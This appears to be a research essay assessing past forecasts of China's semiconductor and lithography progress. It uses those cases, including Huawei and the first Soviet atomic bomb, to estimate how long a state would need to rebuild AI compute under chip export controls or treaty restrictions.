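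CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* concludes that the officials who wrote the October 2022 rules also underestimated how far developers in China could scale AI with large quantities of weaker chips. They could have learned from the 1990s, when Washington limited exports of computers and chips according to a performance measure called MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second). Lewis, in *H200*, recalls that buyers could get around that limit by combining weaker chips, and that officials had to keep updating it as ordinary chips improved.

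### Extrapolating from the last surprise

Hutcheson underestimated China's chipmaking and then overestimated it within three years. He first doubted SMIC's 7 nm process. In 2025 he believed a false rumour of a 5 nm laptop chip and used it to project when China would catch up with the West.

Triolo's views also shifted. In 2021 he expected Chinese chipmaking to freeze near 14 nm. By late 2024 he thought Huawei's network could reach high-volume production with EUV in 2027 if the parts of the system came together in 2026, though in American Affairs he urged caution about all such judgments. By February 2026 his best case for 2027 was only small numbers of chips. Both men had new evidence each time they changed their minds, so the changes don't prove that they overreacted.

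Extrapolating from SMIC's past pace would have predicted its next node too early. The company took two years to go from 14 nm in 2019 to 7 nm in 2021. Another two-year step would have brought 5 nm in 2023, about two years before N+3 reached a phone. Patel and colleagues forecast the node more accurately by studying what it required. In other fields, simple extrapolation is often hard to beat. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock scored the predictions of 284 experts on politics and economics and found that simple statistical rules did better.

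### Secrecy

When TechInsights found SMIC's first 7 nm chip in 2022, SMIC declined to comment and did not mention the technology in its financial statements, according to the South China Morning Post. In its annual report for 2020, SMIC said only that a "second-generation" process had entered risk production, according to Wccftech's *SMIC Bought Disgruntled Chief $3 Million Housing Unit*. That process was probably N+1. If so, the annual report fits what Liang told investors in November 2020 better than it fits his later claim that N+1 was in mass production.

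Information became scarcer as the controls tightened. In May 2024, China's chip industry association warned insiders not to disclose technical details to the media or outside consultants, Triolo writes in American Affairs. He compares this to Chinese supercomputing, where researchers stopped announcing new systems after US controls in 2015. In 2025, Beijing put TechInsights on its Unreliable Entities List for reporting that TSMC had made Huawei-designed chips through a third party, according to American Affairs.

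Forecasters had to rely on information that remained public. One participant on the RAND Forecasting Initiative justified a higher forecast with an analysis of world chip sales and SMIC's revenue shares, which reveal little about the yield of SMIC's best process.

Secrecy can cause errors in either direction, because it hides failures as well as progress. Outsiders may be slow to notice a new process, then overrate it once they find a finished product, because they can't tell from a phone on sale how many chips the factory threw away. But secrecy doesn't excuse every mistake, since ComputeNorth's notice was public for 15 months before TechInsights' discovery made headlines.

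### Forecasts that change the outcome

An alarming forecast can prompt governments to tighten controls, which may then prevent it from coming true. Patel and colleagues assumed in their 5 nm forecast that the rules would not change, but Washington tightened them a month later. Alarm over the Mate 60 Pro could also explain that decision, so it is hard to know whether their article had any influence. N+3 still arrived within the period they forecast.

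If a forecast prompts new export controls, those controls can make an underestimate of China look like an overestimate. Suppose a forecaster predicts that China will make a chip six months later than it would under existing rules. If the forecast leads to a new rule that delays the chip by a year, China will make it six months after the predicted date.

Chinese companies can also weaken controls by anticipating them. They bought equipment and memory before new rules took effect, and *Biden’s Final Export Control Salvo Misfires* (Welch and Schneider, 2024) raises the possibility that these purchases had already made the December 2024 rules partly obsolete. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* concludes that the controls clearly accelerated Beijing's drive for self-reliance, but Allen's figures on toolmakers' research spending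 fit that conclusion poorly.

A forecast that 7 nm is out of SMIC's reach may weaken export controls, because officials who believe it have less reason to refuse SMIC the equipment that would help it get there.

### Can anyone call the bias systematic?

The evidence is too thin to show that forecasters as a group leaned one way. Eight of the ten errors in months are positive at the middle of their range, and the other two are zero. If those eight forecasts were independent and each was equally likely to be early or late, the chance of all eight erring in the same direction would be

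$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^8 \approx 0.8\%$$

But the forecasts are not independent, because four rest on SMIC's plans, three probably on SMEE's, and one on Triolo's contacts. With only three independent sources, the chance of all the forecasts missing in the same direction rises to 2 × (1/2)³, or 25%. The record supports a narrower claim, that SMIC's and SMEE's announced schedules tended to slip.

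When several news outlets repeat one plan, it can look like several forecasts. TrendForce's *SMIC Reportedly to Manufacture 5nm Chips for Huawei Without EUV Machinery* (May 2024) relayed a Wccftech report of 5 nm production that year, along with reports from BusinessKorea and the Financial Times. A reader could have mistaken these for independent confirmation of the Financial Times's February report.

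Many pessimistic claims are too vague to include in the calculation. CSET argued that lithography controls could keep China dependent on foreign AI chips for the "near- to mid-range", which gives no year to check. If a pessimist had predicted in 2020 that SMIC would first sell 7 nm chips in 2027, the table would have a large negative error. The table may therefore lack negative errors partly because pessimists were reluctant to name dates.

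Early verdicts on the policy are also hard to score. Rasser and Wolf (2022), in *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls*, judged that Washington had got the scope, scale and timing right. They wrote two months after the October rules, when there was little evidence of the effects.

Hindsight makes it harder to establish what people expected. After the discovery of the 7 nm mining chip, Clarke wrote in *Misplaced outrage over near-7nm SMIC chip* that informed people in the industry had fully expected it. Hutcheson, who was certainly informed, admitted that he had not. Dick Thurston, TSMC's former chief lawyer, said he "never had any doubt" that SMIC would make 7 nm chips, according to Design & Reuse's *SMIC Well on Its Way to 5-nm Breakthrough, Observers Say*, but he too said this only after SMIC had made them.

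People remember dramatic failures more easily than dull successes. The Twitter thread that declared China's chip industry "reduced to zero overnight" is more memorable than a crowd's correct 97% forecast that SMEE would not add a machine to its website. Tetlock also found that the best-known experts tended to be less accurate than others, so a collection of famous forecasts may look worse than a random sample would.

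Open forecasts could still change the balance. Before its deadline, a forecast can be proved wrong only if China is early, so negative errors should appear first. None has clearly appeared yet, but most of the open forecasts in the table date from 2026 and have had little time to be proved wrong.

Even when an outcome is settled, judging the forecast may depend on how transistor density is measured. Huawei gives its stacked Kirin 9050 Pro an "equivalent" density of 238 million transistors per square millimetre, according to 凤凰网's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026). That exceeds the 138 million of TSMC's N5, so by this measure Patel and colleagues' 5 nm forecast is also right on density. But the chip has two layers, and the density per layer is 119 million, which is below N5's.

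## Estimating how long a state needs to rebuild AI compute

The Chinese record is also relevant to proposals to restrain AI development. Some would let outside parties withhold AI chips from a state, or lock its existing chips with licences that expire unless a regulator renews them. These measures restrain the state only until it can replace the chips with ones nobody else controls. The rebuild time is how long that replacement takes for a given amount of computing power.

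Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, describes a regime that bans training runs above a certain size, moves large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres and tracks new chips from the factory. Barnett expects tracking new chips to be considerably easier than finding old ones, because few factories make them. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, sees dependence on these few factories as the weak point of such plans, because China is investing heavily to end the concentration of chip production.

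There may be little time to deploy chip meters before China can make enough AI chips to train a leading model. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop meters that count a chip's calculations, and another 4 years to make them widespread. If work began now, it would finish between mid-2032 and late 2034. Epoch AI expects that by 2028 Huawei could be making the equivalent of 1 million H100s a year using only Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Barnett estimates that training a leading model takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

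A state would find it hard to rebuild in secret. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates covertly building a chip supply chain as very difficult, and Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, think hidden factories cannot make leading AI chips today. But a state could build openly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) considers a country that joins a treaty, builds a chip industry as a member and then withdraws. Such a country could need almost no time to rebuild after withdrawing.

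### Specifying the target

An estimate of rebuild time needs to specify an amount of compute. Huawei's output in 2026 is under 4% of Nvidia's, which looks negligible in a race with the United States. But it equals 880,000 H100s, almost nine times the upper end of Barnett's range if the chips in that range are H100s. A treaty that limits training runs therefore has to cover much smaller amounts of compute than those that matter to a government that wants to stay ahead.

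Better algorithms also reduce the compute a state needs. Estimates cited by Barnett suggest that they cut the compute required for a given AI capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the slowest rate, a model that takes 100,000 H100s to train today would take about 3,700 in three years. A state may therefore regain a given capability long before it regains its earlier number of chips, provided it can develop or copy the better algorithms.

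The estimate also depends on how compute is measured. Epoch AI's figure of 1 million H100-equivalents for 2028 is based on arithmetic speed, but the same chips equal 2.8 million H100s in memory bandwidth. The target should therefore specify what work the chips must do.

Finally, the target has to list which foreign inputs the state may still use, because a state can replace ASML and still depend on Japan. Even a Chinese lithography machine needs a coater track, the machine that spreads photoresist on the wafer and develops the pattern after exposure. Japan's Tokyo Electron had 89% of that market in 2022, James reports. The best-known Chinese alternative has reached only the 28 nm class. The chairman of a Chinese photoresist maker thinks mass production of the country's core advanced photoresists is five years away.

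### Three stages and their errors

It helps to estimate separately when a state will make its first accelerator with a domestically made processor, when it will produce a given amount of compute per year, and when it will make accelerators without foreign tools. China reached the first milestone while it was still far from producing without foreign tools.

The correction for each date depends on its source. Company and government plans tended to slip, by a median of 8 months for chips and about 20 months for tools, so their dates should move later. For example, the AI Futures Project reports that a group of Chinese academics and chip executives proposed starting trials of an entirely domestic 7 nm production line under the five-year plan that runs to 2030. Adding the 20-month slip for tools to the end of 2030 gives August 2032.

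An estimate based on how long the same work took elsewhere doesn't have this optimistic bias, so its date should stay the same, with a wider range on both sides.

Forecasts of output missed by a factor instead of a number of months. If output grows by a factor g each year, a forecast that is wrong by a factor k is wrong in time by

$$\Delta t = \frac{\ln k}{\ln g}$$

years. Huawei's total computing output grew about 1.5-fold between 2025 and 2026. At that rate, McGuire's median forecast for 2025, which was half the actual number, was about 20 months behind events. The Commerce Department's, at a quarter, was about 40 months behind.

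### Huawei as a worked example

The numbers below illustrate the method and are not a forecast for any particular state. They start in September 2020, when Huawei lost access to TSMC.

The Ascend 910B appeared in 2023, and press reports imply that SMIC was mass-producing it by the end of that year. The first domestically made accelerator therefore took 28 to 39 months. If McGuire's most extreme suspicion is right and TSMC made every 910B and 910C, the first accelerator certain to be made by SMIC is the Ascend 950PR of early 2026, and it took more than five years. That is unlikely, because SMIC reportedly made the 910B with poor yields.

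If large volume means 500,000 H100-equivalents in one year, excluding any chip that might contain a TSMC die, Huawei would reach it at the end of 2026, 75 months after the cut-off. Epoch AI's estimates for the Ascend 950 series add up to 540,000 for that year. The AI Futures Project's range for independence from foreign lithography machines is 2032 to 2038, which is 12 to 18 years after the cut-off.

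| Stage | Time from September 2020 | Widened on each side by | Illustrative range |
|---|---|---|---|
| First accelerator with a home-made processor | 28–39 months | 8 months | 1¾–4 years |
| 500,000 H100-equivalents in a year | 75 months | 20 months (a factor of two in output) | 4½–8 years |
| Commercial 7 nm production on domestic lithography machines | 12–18 years | 20 months | 10–20 years |

These ranges allow for typical errors but not the worst ones, such as the delay of almost four years so far in SMEE's immersion machine. The early ends of the ranges warrant the most caution because no dated Chinese forecast with a known outcome was clearly met early, so the record offers no basis for estimating how large such an error could be.

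### Starting with less

China had a stockpile of foreign memory, an experienced chipmaker and imported DUV machines. Removing these from the estimate one at a time shows how much each mattered.

Losing the memory stockpile would barely change the volume estimate. Of the 540,000 H100-equivalents, about 500,000 come from chips whose memory is probably Chinese. The stockpile mattered mainly before 2026, when nearly every Ascend used foreign HBM. But a state with no memory industry would also lack a company like CXMT, which was founded in 2016 and took about ten years to make HBM in useful quantities.

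Losing the chipmaker would cause a longer delay. SMIC was almost 20 years old when it reached 14 nm in 2019. China's two big memory makers, which began in 2016, became serious producers in about a decade, although memory is a different business. If a new chipmaker needed 10 to 20 years to reach SMIC's 2020 level, it would take roughly 12 to 24 years to produce the first accelerator and 14 to 28 to reach large volume, even with imported machines.

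A state that cannot import DUV machines must build a suitable one before it can make its first 7 nm chip. With a lithography company as advanced as SMEE was in 2020, it would need the 10 to 20 years given in the table. Starting from nothing, it would need 27 to 30 years at the global industry's pace, by the AI Futures Project's count. A later entrant would not necessarily be faster. China's first immersion machine came 23 years after SMEE's founding, whereas the global industry's came 16 years after its first DUV research machine.

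A state that lacked all three could work on them at the same time. Its rebuild time would then fall between the longest of the tasks and their sum:

$$\max(T_{\text{machines}}, T_{\text{chipmaker}}, T_{\text{memory}}) \le T \le T_{\text{machines}} + T_{\text{chipmaker}} + T_{\text{memory}}$$

The lower limit assumes that no task has to wait for another. In practice, a chipmaker learns by running wafers through machines, so it could make little progress before the machines existed. A figure of 27 years or more is not a real forecast, but the comparison suggests that imported lithography machines saved China more time than anything else it had.

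### How far China's case transfers

Counting from September 2020 understates how long China needed, because it had been preparing for years. Beijing set its targets for chips and chip equipment in 2015, and SMIC had taped out its first N+1 design in 2019. Counted from 2015, the first home-made accelerator took about 8 years and the volume target about 11. A state that hadn't prepared for a cut-off would probably need longer than the times in the table.

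China could also buy tools throughout. According to James, ASML's former chief executive, Peter Wennink, has said the company can service most of its machines in China, but not with American parts that fall under export controls. China has therefore not faced a complete cut-off. A treaty that cut off equipment, spare parts and servicing on the same day would leave a state with only the machines it already had, which would wear out.

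Few states could pay for a similar effort. SMIC alone spent $34 billion on plant and equipment from 2021 to 2025, and the third phase of China's main state chip fund is worth $48 billion. A state would also need a large supplier base, since ASML draws on 5,100 suppliers. But some smaller countries already have industries that China lacked. South Korea has the two largest HBM makers, and Japan has Tokyo Electron and most of the resist industry. Each country would lack different parts of the supply chain, so neither China's total time nor its order of stages would fit it well.

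An emergency could shorten the middle stage. Suppose a state used all of a 20,000-wafer-a-month factory for chips like the 910C and accepted a yield of just 5%. With 80 dies per wafer, two dies per chip and a quarter of the assembled chips lost in packaging, it would still get

$$12 \times 20{,}000 \times 80 \times 0.05 \times \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.75 = 360{,}000$$

accelerators a year, or about 280,000 H100-equivalents. No commercial firm would run a factory that way, but a government that feared for its security might. It would need about 3.8 million stacks of HBM as well, including those lost in packaging, and poor yield is no substitute for a lithography machine the state doesn't have.

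Such a state could also keep using the chips it already had while it rebuilt. Huawei obtained enough TSMC dies to cover about two years of shipments, although *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that the best chips are hard to stockpile. AI chips typically last only a few years, according to *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*, If Anyone Builds It's commentary on a draft treaty. If a state's chips lasted four years and rebuilding took six, it would be without working chips for two years instead of six.

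### The first Soviet atomic bomb

American intelligence faced a similar forecasting problem after 1945, when the United States alone had the atomic bomb and was trying to keep uranium and equipment from the Soviet Union. The first Soviet test took place on 29 August 1949. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces the earlier estimates. Errors are in months, and negative numbers mean the bomb came earlier than estimated.

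| US estimate | Predicted date of the first bomb | Signed error |
|---|---|---|
| October 1946 | Between 1950 and 1953 | −4 |
| June 1947 | January 1950 at the very earliest | −4 |
| December 1947 | Doubtful before 1953, almost certainly not before 1951 | −40 from 1953; −16 from 1951 |
| July 1948, repeated in August 1949 | Most probably mid-1953, mid-1950 at the earliest | −46; −10 |

The estimates became less accurate over time, and the agency circulated the last one five days before the test. Even the dates analysts considered the earliest possible fell after the test.

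One cause was that analysts used American experience as a timetable. In June 1947 they assumed that the Soviets had at best a small reactor like the American one of December 1942, then added the time the United States had needed to get from there to a bomb. They made no allowance for published American research, spies, captured German scientists or the knowledge that a bomb could work. The AI Futures Project makes the same kind of calculation in its lithography forecast, although it discusses most of these advantages and warns that its dates are only a starting point.

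The other cause was misplaced confidence that a uranium shortage would hold the Soviets back. Prewar geological surveys suggested that they had little uranium, and analysts believed export controls were slowing the programme further. Then a source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in eastern Germany, reported that it was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, when the whole United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. That was enough calcium to produce up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month, but analysts played down the report because it didn't fit their figures for Soviet ore. By July 1948 they had accepted that those figures were too low. That month's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, available from Atomic Archive, raises the expected number of bombs but still gives mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first one.

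Estimates of Huawei's output based on SMIC's wafers were wrong for a similar reason, because they left out the dies Huawei got from TSMC. If a state is buying far more of one input than the supposed bottleneck would let it use, the estimate of the bottleneck is probably wrong.

American forecasts of the Soviet bomb were too late, while forecasts that gave dates for Chinese chipmaking tended to be too early. A likely reason is that forecasters of Chinese chips could repeat SMIC's and SMEE's announced schedules, which were optimistic, whereas Stalin's government announced nothing about its bomb programme. If a state rebuilt its compute in secret, forecasters would again have no announced schedules to repeat, and moving their dates later to allow for delays would be a mistake. In October 1946 the middle of the American range was 62 months away, but the Soviet Union tested a bomb after 34. Cutting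 the time to the early end of each range roughly in half would guard against an error of that size.

The Soviet bomb project is a guide to how long a state needs to make its first AI chip, but not to how long it needs to produce chips in volume, because one accelerator doesn't change the balance of power as one bomb did. The Soviets could also make do with ore that was often as little as 1–2% uranium, while the Americans had ore of 50% or more. A chipmaker can similarly accept poor yields, but it has no low-quality substitute for a missing machine. Many steps in making AI chips also depend on a single company, whereas *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each type of nuclear-related equipment under international control.

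A chip programme may be harder to observe than a nuclear weapons programme in one respect. By the spring of 1949 the United States was routinely operating an interim network to detect atomic tests, according to the National Security Archive. Outsiders learned about SMIC's processes by buying products and taking them apart, which they could not do if a state kept its accelerators in its own data centres.

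### Faster engineering with AI

Chinese engineers can now use AI that ASML did not have when it developed its machines. The AI Futures Project points out that EUV machines run on millions of lines of code, which coding agents can already help write. Better simulations could replace some physical experiments, and automated laboratories could speed up others. But much of the work is still testing materials and processes, and engineers have to show that a new machine works on real wafers. JP Morgan analysts quoted in The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) stress reliability over thousands of wafer runs.

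A simple formula shows why the slow part matters most. If AI makes a share s of the work k times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, a job that used to take T years takes

$$T' = T\left(1 - s + \frac{s}{k}\right)$$

The AI Futures Project's dates for 7 nm-capable DUV machines, 2032 to 2038, are about 5 to 11 years away. If AI made a fifth of the remaining work ten times faster, the range would move to about 2031–2036. If it sped up half the work that much, the range would be about 2030–2033. In the second case, even infinitely fast AI could save at most half the time, unless it also sped up the experiments.

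Nobody has measured either number for lithography, and the AI Futures Project lists the question among its largest uncertainties. The Chinese record cannot settle it, because most of the engineering behind N+1, N+2 and the first Ascend chips predates capable coding agents.

A state trying to rebuild might still get this help even if it were denied chips. Barnett notes that a model that took tens of thousands of chips to train can run on a few, and that the weights of the leading open models take up only about a terabyte. A state could keep copies and run them on chips it already had. It would have fewer AI engineers than a country with millions of accelerators, but that may not limit the pace of work that has to wait for wafers and test results.
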